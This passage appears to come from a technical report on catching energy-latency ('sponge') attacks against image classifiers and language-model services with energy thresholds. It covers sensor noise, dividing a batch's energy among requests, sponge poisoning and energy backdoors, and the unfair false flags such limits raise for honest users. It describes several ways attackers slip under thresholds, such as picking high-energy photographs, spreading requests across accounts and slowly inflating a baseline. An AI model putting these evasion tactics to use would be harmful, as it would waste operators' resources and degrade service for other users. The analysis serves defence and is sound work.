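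The false-positive rate has the same problem. On WSC at size 30, natural text uses an average of 574 millijoules, with a standard deviation of 140. The same underlying model uses about 510 millijoules, with almost no variation, on natural sentences of that size from the other two language-understanding tasks, which suggests that no input of that size can use much less. The spread on WSC would then have to come mainly from a small number of natural sentences that use much more energy. The mean-plus-three rule could therefore flag far more than the 0.135 per cent of natural inputs expected from a bell curve.

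Averages are more informative when the attack inputs all use nearly the same amount of energy. The tailored sponge examples for the 2016 English–German translator average about 46,000 millijoules above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.06 millijoules, so the threshold would catch practically all of them.

### Image classifiers

Natural and sponge inputs differ much less in energy use on image classifiers, which leaves less room for a threshold. Shumailov and colleagues made sponge images with their evolutionary search and with a gradient-based method, which uses the network's internal numbers to calculate which pixel changes will produce more non-zero values. The table gives average energy use in millijoules, again with limits calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

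| Model | Natural mean ± standard deviation | Mean-plus-three limit | Evolutionary sponge mean | Gradient-based sponge mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 51.745 ± 0.506 | 53.263 | 51.816 | 53.359 |
| ResNet-50 | 160.573 ± 1.399 | 164.770 | 160.887 | 164.727 |
| ResNet-101 | 253.004 ± 1.345 | 257.039 | 254.182 | 258.526 |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.247 ± 1.199 | 150.844 | 149.564 | 152.595 |
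| DenseNet-161 | 282.296 ± 2.237 | 289.007 | 287.153 | 288.427 |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.886 ± 1.708 | 240.010 | 239.845 | 237.745 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 85.077 ± 0.683 | 87.126 | 84.513 | 87.511 |

The gradient-based average exceeds the limit on ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, but not on ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 or DenseNet-201. The evolutionary average does not exceed the limit on any of the seven, and on MobileNet-V2 it is lower than the natural average.

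Individual images can exceed the limit even when their average is below it. On DenseNet-201, the evolutionary images average only 0.165 millijoules below the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.522 millijoules. If their energy use followed a bell curve, a little over a third of them would exceed the limit.

A lower limit catches more attack inputs. With k = 2 instead of 3, the average for the gradient-based attack would exceed the limit on six of the seven models, and the average for the evolutionary attack would exceed it on two. But if energy use follows a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of natural images would also exceed the limit, 17 times as many as with k = 3. That is a lot of natural images to reject to stop an attack that raises energy use by 1 to 3 per cent.

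Where the gradient-based average exceeds the k = 3 limit, the excess is 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, too small to show up in a single reading from real hardware.

A later experiment in *Energy-Latency Attacks* allows a more direct check because it gives the lowest and highest energy use for each kind of image as well as the average. The researchers ran several attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, using small images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They expressed energy as a percentage of what a chip would use if it never skipped a zero. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, natural images ranged from 84.96 to 88.30 per cent.

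If an operator sets the threshold at the highest value among the natural images in the test, none of those images would trigger it. Neither would any sponge image made with either of the 2020 methods, on any of the four combinations of model and dataset. Some of the gradient-based images used less energy than any natural image, apparently because the search had settled on a poor solution.

A much simpler attack did exceed the limit on ResNet-18. It uses images of nearly uniform shade with faint random noise, which need very little computation to prepare. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value for these images was 88.45 per cent, just above the natural maximum of 88.30. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest was 89.46, compared with a natural maximum of 88.81. A threshold on ResNet-18 would have caught all of these images, but on MobileNet-V2 the same kind of image stayed within the natural range and would have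 passed.

Instead of energy, an operator could record the share of non-zero activations, which is easier to measure and which Gu and colleagues describe as a lightweight way to look for sponge inputs. For the uniform images on ResNet-18, this leads to the same result as energy, with an equally narrow gap. On CIFAR-10, the uniform images produced at least 64.3 per cent non-zero values after the step that sets negatives to zero, while natural images produced at most 64.1 per cent.

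An attacker can also use ordinary photographs instead of crafted images. Shumailov and colleagues found that a classifier consistently uses more energy on some subjects than on others. For ResNet-18, photographs of greenhouses and howler monkeys took some of the most energy to classify, while those labelled "wing" and "spotlight" took some of the least. They point out that someone could drain a device by sending it only photographs from the high-energy classes. A threshold set to let natural photographs through would let most of these through too.

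## Can the energy readings and the baseline be trusted?

The limits in the previous section came from a simulated chip. Readings from real hardware vary even when the input stays the same, and a reading from a GPU shared by many customers shows only their combined total. A translation request that uses 28 times the usual energy stands out on almost any meter, but the 1 to 3 per cent increases on image classifiers can easily be hidden by normal variation or by other customers' usage.

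### Processor counters, GPU sensors and simulators

Intel processors keep running totals of the energy they use, through a feature called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). Software measures the energy a job uses by subtracting the total before the job from the total after it. Shumailov and colleagues used RAPL for their CPU tests and considered it accurate as long as software does not read it too often. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) cites tests in which RAPL's error was about ±2 watts at the 95th percentile and its value updated roughly every millisecond.

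NVIDIA's GPUs report power and energy through a software library called NVML, which many people read with a command-line tool, nvidia-smi. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation listed the readings as accurate to within 5 watts, but they found an error of 5 per cent, which is 35 watts on a chip that draws 700. On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre GPUs, the sensor sampled only 25 per cent of the running time. When they ran the same work repeatedly on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

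GPU readings are also slow compared with the work they measure. In *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026), the energy counter on two H100s updated every 100 milliseconds. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes about 6.7 milliseconds to write a token on an H100 (Luo, Wang and colleagues, *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, 2026), so it writes about 15 tokens between updates. A very short request can start and finish before the next update. GPU makers' power readings can also lag by hundreds of milliseconds (*Magneton*, 2025).

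Energy used by one request can be counted in the next request's reading. Using an external sensor, *PowerSensor3* (2025) recorded an NVIDIA GPU taking more than a second to return to idle power after a job ended. In the same tests, an AMD GPU's built-in energy readings closely matched the external sensor's, so the accuracy of built-in sensors depends on the GPU model.

The software that collects the readings can introduce further errors. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image networks on an H100 and compared the GPU's energy readings with those from a calibrated meter on the server's power supply. The nvidia-smi readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's over whole training runs, but only 0.64 over single passes through the training data. The researchers had asked for ten readings a second,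 but in 39 per cent of the passes they got ten or fewer in about 12 seconds. Reading NVML directly raised the correlation for single passes to 0.99. A high correlation means the two sets of readings rise and fall together, though one can still be consistently higher than the other.

Some hardware has no usable energy counter. NVIDIA's GB10, a chip for running AI on small local machines, reports temperatures, clock speeds and dozens of kinds of processor activity, but *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found no energy reading for its CPU, its memory or the chip as a whole. An operator would need an external meter to use an energy threshold there.

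Simulators avoid measurement noise, but their results depend on the energy values set for each operation and memory fetch, and on whether a real chip saves energy in the same way as the simulated one.

### How many readings it takes to see a small increase

Shumailov and colleagues describe in an appendix how hard it was to detect sponge images on real hardware. The GPU repeatedly sped up, grew hot and slowed down to cool, so its energy use changed for reasons unrelated to the images. The standard deviation of the energy readings was more than 15 per cent and grew as the temperature rose, and the researchers concluded that they could not evaluate the readings. The paper's main text cites this appendix as showing a statistically significant difference on GPUs, but the appendix reports such a difference only for a CPU.

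The CPU test ran natural, random and sponge images through MobileNet in random order. The temperature took about 30,000 samples to settle. After that, about 100 observations of each kind of image were enough to tell the three kinds apart, compared with up to about 300 while the temperature was still changing.

The appendix reports that sponge images used 1.5 per cent more energy on the CPU and over 7 per cent more on the simulated chip. The 7 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, in which MobileNet's sponge images used at most 3 per cent more simulated energy than natural images. They used up to 8 per cent more than random images, so the appendix's baseline may be random images. If so, the gap between sponge and natural images on the CPU could be smaller than 1.5 per cent.

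Telling two groups of images apart is much easier than judging a single image. A standard formula gives the approximate number of readings an operator needs to average:

n ≈ ((z_α + z_β) × σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the readings and δ is the increase the operator wants to detect. The values z_α and z_β come from the bell curve and depend on the error rates the operator will accept. For a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, they are 2.33 and 1.28. With σ = 15 per cent and δ = 7 per cent, n is (3.61 × 15 / 7)², or about 60. If δ is 1.5 per cent, n is about 1,300.

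The table gives the number of readings for other noise levels. These figures are illustrative arithmetic and do not come from an experiment.

| Standard deviation of readings | 50% increase | 7% increase | 1.5% increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15% | 2 | 60 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 1 | 7 | 145 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 6 |

If single readings have a standard deviation of 15 per cent, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of legitimate requests would catch only about 3 per cent of requests that use 7 per cent more energy. The operator could run a suspicious input 60 times and average the readings, but that would waste far more energy than the attack. Averaging over an account's requests requires no extra runs, but an attacker can spread the requests over many accounts.

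The formula requires independent readings, but readings taken moments apart on the same hot GPU are not independent. σ must also account for all the variation in the readings. On a live service, this includes differences between legitimate requests, which for a language model are usually much larger than the sensor's error.

Recent laboratory measurements are much less noisy than those from 2020. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that identical runs on an H100 differed by 0.1 to 4.3 per cent, with the largest differences mostly in short runs. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (2026) that repeated runs on an A800 GPU varied by about 1 per cent. Those were controlled runs of whole batches, so readings from a live service would probably vary more.

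Taking more readings doesn't correct a consistent bias in the meter or the machine. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that two H100s differed by 3.0 to 3.7 per cent in the energy they used for the same basic step. Even with 1,300 readings on one card, an operator could not establish a 1.5 per cent increase over a baseline from the other. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency on two similarly configured servers sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10. A gap that wide could hide most of the attacks described so far, so each machine, or at least each type of machine, needs its own baseline.

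### Dividing a batch's energy among its requests

Services usually run many requests through a language model together in a batch. At each step, the GPU fetches the model's weights from memory once and uses them to write the next token for every request in the batch. This saves a lot of energy. Luo, Li and colleagues measured an average of 1,989 joules for eight requests in one batch and 8,532 joules for the same eight run separately. The GPU's energy reading gives only the total, so the operator has to work out each request's share.

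The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is a common standard for a fair split. It assigns each request the extra energy it adds to the batch, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined. Measuring it exactly means running every possible subset of the batch. Eight requests have 255 non-empty subsets and 32 have about 4.3 billion, so a live service has to use a simpler method.

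The usual shortcut is to split the energy among requests in proportion to their tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues compared this with exact Shapley values for 80 groups of eight requests and found that it assigned about a quarter of the energy to the wrong requests. In the worst case, a request with a prompt of 8,254 tokens was assigned 2,528 joules when its fair share was 975.

Counting each output token as five input tokens, in line with commercial prices, does not solve the problem. The table shows four of the eight requests in one batch that Luo, Wang and colleagues measured.

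| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Energy by token split (J) | Fair share (J) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 120 | 14 | 14.2 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 987 | 413 | 227.6 | 356.8 |
| 4 | 4,157 | 124 | 356.3 | 126.8 |
| 5 | 173 | 110 | 53.9 | 50.2 |

With a limit of 340 joules, the token split would flag only request 4 of the eight requests, while the fair split would flag only request 2. This error is a problem for a security measure because the token split assigns too much energy to long prompts, which honest users send when they ask about a document, and too little to long outputs, which most attacks on language models try to produce.

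Luo, Wang and colleagues found that the energy of a step has two parts. One is a shared amount, a, which hardly depends on how many requests are in the batch and goes mostly on reading the weights. The other is what each request adds through its own tokens. The fair share then has a simple form:

fair share = own energy + a/m₁ + a/m₂ + …

where m₁, m₂ and so on are the numbers of requests in each step that the request takes part in. They built software that keeps this account while vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, is running. It adds 47 microseconds to each step.

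Live attribution of energy to individual requests becomes less accurate when requests arrive and leave at different times, because removing one request would have changed the timing of the others. In a test with 128 requests, it assigned about 9 per cent of the energy to the wrong ones, again giving too much to long inputs and too little to long outputs. The researchers can correct most of this error by simulating the schedule afterwards, but by then it is too late to stop a request.

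Even when energy is divided fairly among the requests in a batch, each request's share depends on how busy the service is. One step of a 7-billion-parameter model, which generates one token per request, used 2.66 joules with a single request and 9.15 joules with 256. A 400-token reply would therefore use about 1,060 joules alone, roughly 74 times the 14 joules it would use in a full batch. If the operator measured the baseline one request at a time, a reply ten times as long as usual could pass unnoticed in a full batch. With a baseline from the busiest hour, the operator would instead flag ordinary requests at night, when batches are smaller.

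The effect is also large in more typical conditions. When Luo, Wang and colleagues enlarged a batch from 32 requests to 256, the fair shares of the original 32 fell to between 29 and 86 per cent of their previous values. The shares of requests with long outputs fell the most.

An operator can avoid much of this by applying the limit only to a request's own energy, not the shared part. As batches grew from 16 to 256 requests, the shared part fell from 70.6 to 5.4 joules per request, while own energy averaged between 16.9 and 20.5. The researchers calculate own energy from the numbers of input and output tokens, using values they calibrate once for each model and type of GPU. A threshold on own energy is therefore a limit on a weighted token count, and live sensor readings don't affect which requests it flags.

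### What the proxy measures miss

Token counts are the most practical proxy for a language model's energy use because they are exact and the serving software already has them for every request. The counts have to include hidden reasoning tokens, and input and output tokens need different weights. Token counts don't reflect differences in hardware or batch size, although this can be an advantage when the threshold applies to individual users.

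Energy per token can fall during an attack that raises total energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) models the energy of a request as a fixed amount plus an amount for each output token. Suppose the fixed part is 100 joules and each token adds 2. A 50-token reply uses 200 joules, or 4 per token, while a 1,000-token reply uses 2,100 joules, or 2.1 per token. An attack that lengthened replies this much would multiply total energy by more than ten but look like an improvement in efficiency.

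Latency needs no special sensor either, but it varies with the state of the hardware. Shumailov and colleagues found latency noisier than energy during their attacks. On the grammar task with inputs of size 30, sponge examples used 28 per cent more GPU energy than natural sentences but took 18 per cent less time, so a latency limit would have missed them. Latency also depends on other people's requests. Luo, Wang and colleagues recorded one step that took 158 milliseconds because it included a new prompt of 7,142 tokens. The other users in the batch waited about 24 times as long as usual for their next token, and a strict latency limit might have flagged them instead of the sender of the long prompt.

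Operation counts measure how much arithmetic a model does but leave out the energy used to fetch data from memory. This omission can be serious. In tests by Luo, Wang and colleagues, the shared energy, mostly spent reading weights, made up 11 to 90 per cent of the total. Memory-traffic counters can account for some of the missing energy, but someone has to calibrate them against a real energy meter first.

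The share of non-zero activations is useful only on chips that skip zeros. It does not indicate how long an output is, so it is a poor choice for a language model.

### Detecting processor attacks from energy traces

Energy readings have worked well as a detector in another field. *MAD-EN* (2022) used RAPL to look for programs that steal secrets by exploiting a processor's design, such as Spectre attacks. Its detector examines a trace of 3,000 successive readings instead of comparing one total with a limit. Dipta and Gulmezoglu trained a neural network on traces from 15 attack variants and 35 harmless applications, all on one laptop.

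In the final test, the detector caught all 150 attack traces and flagged one of 500 harmless ones (0.2 per cent). These results are excellent, but the sample is small. Even if the traces were independent, catching 150 out of 150 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 2 per cent. At the measured false-positive rate, a laptop that checked one 30-second trace after another would raise about six false alarms a day.

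Dipta and Gulmezoglu report an interval of 500 microseconds between readings, which would make a trace 1.5 seconds long, but they also say that a trace takes about 30 seconds, so the real interval was probably about 10 milliseconds. Shortening the traces to about 5 seconds lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, from 0.999 to 0.959. Collecting the readings slowed other programs by 9 per cent on average.

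These results support analysing the pattern of energy use over time, but they may not carry over to a model service. The attacks made the processor do unusual work, and one doubled its energy use during decryption, whereas a sponge example mostly makes a language model do its normal work for longer. The laptop detector also used energy readings that updated quickly, and it was trained on the same attacks it had to detect. On an H100 whose energy counter updates every 100 milliseconds, collecting 3,000 readings would take five minutes, and the GPU might serve thousands of requests from different people in that time.

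### When the baseline goes out of date

A baseline is specific to a model, its hardware and its kind of traffic. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that the shared energy of a step was 0.172 to 0.212 joules per gigabyte of weights on an H100 and 0.252 to 0.282 on another NVIDIA GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. Moving a model from the H100 to the RTX PRO 6000 could therefore raise the shared energy by roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Replacing a model with one ten times its size would multiply the shared energy by about ten.

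Changes in traffic can matter just as much. In batches of eight requests, the shared energy made up 83 to 89 per cent of the total for conversations, where most of the work is writing replies. For coding requests with long prompts and short answers, it made up 18 per cent. If a chat service became popular with programmers, its old baseline would be wrong even if the model and hardware had stayed the same.

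Recalibrating for new hardware is quick, since the benchmark that Luo, Wang and colleagues use takes 2.5 to 17.8 minutes for each combination of model and GPU. Keeping the baseline current as customers' requests change is harder, because the operator has to sample recent requests, and some of those may come from an attacker trying to raise the threshold. Monitors that read the queries have the same problem.

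It helps to run a fixed set of test requests regularly under the same load. If their energy use rises, something has changed in the model, the software or the hardware. If it stays the same while the energy use of customers' requests rises, the traffic has changed. The operator still has to find out whether the new traffic is an attack or just a new group of users.

### Models that someone has tampered with

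Sponge poisoning alters the model itself so that it uses more energy on every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* that an attacker can do this by controlling only a few of the training updates, which could happen when a company outsources training or when many devices train a model together. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as unnoticeable, so ordinary quality tests would probably not reveal the attack.

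Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could cancel almost all of the benefit of specialised accelerator chips. The resulting rise in energy use depends on how much the chip was saving. On ResNet-18, losing the whole saving from skipped zeros would raise energy use by the 15 per cent mentioned earlier. On DenseNet-161, where Shumailov and colleagues used a simulator to estimate the saving at 29 per cent, the rise would be about 41 per cent.

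Poisoning that raises the energy use of every request by 15 per cent is expensive, but a threshold can miss it if the operator measures the baseline afterwards. Suppose natural inputs use an average of 100 millijoules on the clean model, with a standard deviation of 1 millijoule, and the operator sets the limit three standard deviations above the mean, at 103. Poisoning raises the average to 115 with the same spread. Almost every request would exceed the old limit, but a baseline measured after the poisoning gives a limit of 118, and the service looks normal.

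A sudden jump in flagged requests after a model update can be a sign that someone has tampered with the model to make it use more energy. If the operator assumes that the baseline is out of date and measures a new one, the new baseline will hide the attack. It is safer to run the same inputs through the new model and a trusted earlier version on the same machine. Because this compares groups of readings rather than single ones, a few hundred inputs may be enough to reveal even a small increase. A legitimate update can also increase energy use, so the operator would still need to look for the cause.

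Repairing a poisoned model is harder. Cinà and colleagues studied ways to bring its energy use back down and concluded that they may be too expensive for most users. Going back to a trusted version is simpler if the operator has kept one.

An energy backdoor is a form of tampering that makes a model use much more energy on inputs containing a particular trigger, while its energy use on ordinary inputs stays normal. Profiling the model on natural inputs would not reveal the backdoor, even if the results were compared with those of a clean version. But the baseline remains accurate, so a threshold on live requests can still catch the triggered ones if they use enough extra energy. The sender may not know about the trigger, as with the programmers whose code library had been poisoned, so a high reading is a reason to check the model before suspending the account.

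## Which honest users does a threshold stop?

Honest requests that use a lot of energy tend to come from the same people, such as those who write in certain languages, upload long documents or leave a coding agent running for hours. A threshold with an overall false-positive rate of 1 per cent can therefore stop a third of one group's honest requests.

### Photographs of open sky

Shumailov and colleagues found that largely the same subjects take the most energy to classify across different networks, although the gap between subjects is smaller on the DenseNet models. For ResNet-18, these subjects include greenhouses and howler monkeys. A gardening app whose users photograph greenhouses would therefore stay close to the limit even if its developer switched to another image classifier.

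*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explains why some photographs take more energy to process. A network's filters respond to patterns such as edges, so on a flat patch of colour their outputs cluster near zero. The next step rescales and shifts those outputs, more often upwards than downwards in common networks. A small upward shift is enough to make a tight cluster almost entirely positive, which leaves few zeros for the chip to skip. Flat patches are common in photographs of the sky or of marine life under water.

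The researchers ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through seven classifiers and picked the 100 with the largest share of non-zero values. On ResNet-18 these photographs averaged 68.0 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for the whole set. Sponge images made with the two 2020 methods averaged 66.8 and 67.2 per cent, with almost no variation. A limit high enough to let every photograph through would therefore also let through almost all of those sponge images. A limit could separate the two more easily on the DenseNet models, where sponge images had clearly more non-zero values than the 100 photographs.

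Picking a photograph took under a second of computing on ResNet-18, while evolving a sponge image took about 25 minutes. An attacker can also pick photographs using a different model from the one under attack. The rank correlation of 0.636 that Müller and Quiring report for two of the classifiers implies that, for about 82 per cent of random pairs of photographs, the same photograph produces more non-zero values in both. An honest diver or plane spotter could send the same files as the attacker, so no limit on single requests can distinguish between them.

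Little energy is at stake for image classifiers, since sponge images with a similar share of non-zero values used only about 3 per cent more energy in the 2020 data. An operator whose users mostly photograph the sea can also adapt the model to such photographs. When Müller and Quiring retrained ResNet-18 on 2,510 fairly uniform photographs, the share of zero values on similar photographs rose by 4.5 per cent on average. The experiment was small, with 216 test images.

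### The same text in other languages

Differences between honest users are much larger for language models. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually learns its vocabulary from text that is mostly English, so it breaks other languages into more pieces. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in professional translations of the same news articles on seven current tokenizers. French took 31 to 58 per cent more tokens than English, including 45 per cent more on the tokenizer that Anthropic's latest Claude models share. On the six tokenizers that Serval tested with all 124 translations, the median language took 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, and Khmer took 2.43 to 14.32 times as many.

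In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) made a similar count with 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. On o200k, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Amharic took 6.76 times as many tokens as English, and Yorùbá took 3.14 times as many. Câmara founded a company that develops a competing kind of tokenizer, but anyone can repeat the count because the tokenizers are public. Legal text may exaggerate the gap, since Câmara cites another 2026 study that found a ratio of 2.37 for Yorùbá on programming lessons.

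Neither study measured energy. The table estimates how these ratios would affect a threshold, using the earlier example distribution, in which the logarithm of a request's energy follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These estimates assume that the operator set the limit at the 99th percentile of English requests, that people ask for the same things in every language, and that energy is proportional to the number of tokens.

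| Language | Tokens relative to English (o200k) | Honest requests above the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| French | 1.36 | 2.2% |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 3.2% |
| Yorùbá | 3.14 | 12% |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 12% |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 34% |

With Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, Khmer's ratio of 14.32 would put 63 per cent of honest Khmer requests above the limit. A baseline drawn from all customers would hardly help if few customers write in Khmer, because their requests would barely move the 99th percentile.

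The gap also makes people reach a limit sooner in a long conversation, because many applications resend the whole history to the model at every turn. Serval simulated an agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn. At a French ratio of 1.41, the French prompt passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41.

Misspelt text also splits into more tokens, which affects people with dyslexia, language learners and anyone who pastes in a badly scanned page. A few extra tokens make no practical difference when a chat reply runs to several hundred. They matter more on a model that always gives a short answer, because its limit can be very close to ordinary use. On the grammar task from 2020, the mean-plus-three limit was about 5 per cent of the way from the natural average to the random-text average, so a sentence with a few typing errors could exceed it.

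### Long documents, hard questions and bad luck

Honest requests vary widely in length. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 6.12 billion requests that about 315,000 users sent to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Prompts ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with some far longer, and most outputs had between 10 and 1,000 tokens. The totals average about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request.

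Suppose someone asks for a 400-token summary of a 100,000-token report, and the operator counts each output token as five input tokens, in line with commercial prices. The request comes to 102,000 units, about 13 times the platform's average. The reasoning attack by Liu and colleagues produced an average of 18,759 output tokens, or about 94,000 units. A threshold low enough to stop the average attack would therefore also stop the summary. Prices overstate the energy that long prompts use, so a better weighting would help, but processing the report would still take a lot of energy.

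Some users send such requests all the time. Nixon and colleagues found that certain users consistently send short prompts while others send much longer ones. The first section's figure, a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a hundred requests, is based on every request carrying the same independent risk. In practice the risk differs between users, so some may never see a false flag while others see one every day.

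Honest users' habits also change. On this platform the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under 100 in a year, while the spread of output lengths grew. A limit set at a fixed multiple of the median would have fallen by at least half, and users who still wanted long answers would have started to exceed it.

Hard questions produce long reasoning. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, found that the reasoning in one DeepSeek-R1 workload could average four times the length of the answers, and that outputs were longer and more variable than for models that don't reason. The ratio of reasoning to answer fell into two clusters, which the study attributes to two kinds of task. A limit set between the clusters would mostly stop people with one kind of task. Honest demand can also cause an outage. Zhang and colleagues attribute disruptions at DeepSeek after the launch of R1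 to heavy traffic and reasoning that took more computation than expected.

Chance can also push an honest user over the threshold, because a language model picks each token partly at random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes an experiment that collected 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from real chats. The answers to a single prompt varied widely in length, and a few were very long. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) reports the same pattern. Someone can therefore ask an ordinary question, exceed the threshold, then ask it again and get a normal reply.

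The scheduling study also derives a power law for the tail, in which the chance of an answer longer than x tokens is proportional to 1/xᵃ for some constant a. Raising the limit then removes false positives slowly. If a were 2, doubling the limit would cut them to a quarter, however high the limit already was. With a bell curve, doubling a high limit would remove almost all of them.

### Coding agents

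A threshold for agents has to cover the whole task, but honest users' tasks vary much more in cost than single runs of the model. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A step is one run of the model, a request is everything the agent does in response to one instruction, and a session can contain many requests. The table gives the cost of steps, requests and sessions at list prices.

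| Unit | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Step | $0.07 | $0.20 | $0.72 | 10 |
| Request | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 | 28 |
| Session | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 | 292 |

In Dong and Lu's tests, a malicious add-on multiplied an agent's median input by at most 16.4. If an attack multiplied the cost of the median request here by the same factor, that request would cost $5.41, well below the $9.33 that one honest request in a hundred exceeds. The median session would cost about $10, and more than a tenth of honest sessions cost more than that. The comparison is rough because Dong and Lu counted tokens on different tasks.

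A service that charges by the token would lose the most revenue per session by blocking the expensive ones. The top 1 per cent of sessions cost at least $178 each and together make up at least 19 per cent of the total cost.

A step can cost more after a long pause, because services store intermediate results from earlier steps only for a limited time. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data reused about 119,000 stored tokens and added 875 new ones. Reading a stored token costs about a tenth as much as processing it again, so the input for that step costs about nine times as much if the service has deleted the results. Most of these losses happened while the agent was waiting for its user, so a developer who resumes work after a break could set off a flag.

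These developers were mostly researchers recording their own work, and other groups may behave differently. *CacheWise* (2026) studied people using Claude Code on open-source projects and found a median session of 36 minutes, compared with 5.1 minutes in Zhu and colleagues' data. A baseline from one group would be a poor guide to the other.

### Ten thousand false alarms a day

The example in the first section had a precision of about 8 per cent. A large service with few attacks does worse. Suppose it receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks, and its threshold catches every attack while flagging 0.1 per cent of honest requests. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so only 100 of 10,100 flags are correct, or 1 per cent. If s is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

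precision = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

The next table keeps perfect detection and the same false-positive rate but changes the number of attacks.

| Attacks per day | Share of requests | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,990 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 99% |

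If a threshold catches every attack, half its flags are correct when attacks and false positives are equally common. Li and colleagues brought down a private server with five requests a minute. One attacker keeping up that rate would send 7,200 requests a day, and about 42 per cent of flags would then be correct. That might justify a closer look at an account, but it is far too low to justify suspending it.

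The total number of flags can be useful even when individual flags are unreliable. If 20,000 requests exceed the limit on a day when the operator expects 10,000, something has changed. But the operator couldn't distinguish a hundred extra attacks from normal daily variation.

Raising the limit improves precision but lets attackers waste more energy. To reach 50 per cent precision with only 100 attacks a day, the operator would need a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent. In the example distribution with a median of 1,000 joules, the limit would rise from about 22,000 joules to 71,000. Estimating that false-positive rate to within about 10 per cent would take a baseline of 10 million honest requests, a full day's traffic.

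### Separate limits for different groups

The obvious remedy is to base each request's limit on similar requests, so that Khmer requests are compared with other Khmer requests. This takes a lot of data, because 20 languages, five ranges of prompt length and four kinds of task make 400 groups. The conformal rule needs at least 999 honest requests in each group to support a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or about 400,000 in total. Estimating each group's false-positive rate to within 10 per cent of its true value would take about 40 million. The groups that most need their own limit often have the fewest requests.

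To set a limit for another language, the operator can measure its token ratio to English once on translated text, as Serval and Câmara did, and multiply the English limit by that ratio. The operator has to repeat the count for each tokenizer, because token counts differ even for the same English text. The latest Claude tokenizer split Serval's English articles into 84,000 tokens, while the others produced between 52,000 and 54,000.

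If an operator sets separate limits, an attacker will choose the loosest. If the Amharic limit is 6.76 times the English one, a prompt in Amharic can waste 6.76 times as much energy before the system stops it, provided that the attack still works in that language. If long prompts get a higher limit, an attacker can paste in extra text to get it. The operator can guess the task from the model a customer selects, since people use some models mainly for coding and others for reasoning, but an attacker can select the reasoning model too.

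If paying customers get a higher limit, attackers have to pay to use it. But the fee may be small compared with the cost of the resources they waste, especially on a flat monthly plan, and they can use stolen cards or accounts. Honest users on the free tier, including students with hard problems and people who write in languages that take many tokens, still face the strict limit.

The operator could also compare each user's energy use with their own past use. This would suit the person who uploads a long report every morning, but it doesn't help new customers, who have no history, or people whose work changes. Nixon and colleagues describe one heavy user who spent most of a month on a few models and then briefly tried many others. An attacker can exploit a personal baseline by starting with ordinary requests and making them use slightly more energy each week.

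### Waiting for several flags

An operator can tolerate more false positives by acting only on accounts with several flags. Suppose each user sends 100 requests a day and a limit flags 0.1 per cent of English requests. If flags were independent, about 10 per cent of English-speaking users would get at least one flag a day, but only 0.015 per cent would get three or more.

The rule protects users who are flagged by chance, but it does much less for people whose requests always use a lot of energy. Their repeated flags make a biased limit look more convincing. Under the same assumptions, this limit would flag 2.8 per cent of Khmer requests, and 53 per cent of Khmer speakers would get three or more flags a day. If 1,000 of the 100,000 users write in Khmer, the rule would single out about 15 English speakers and 530 Khmer speakers.

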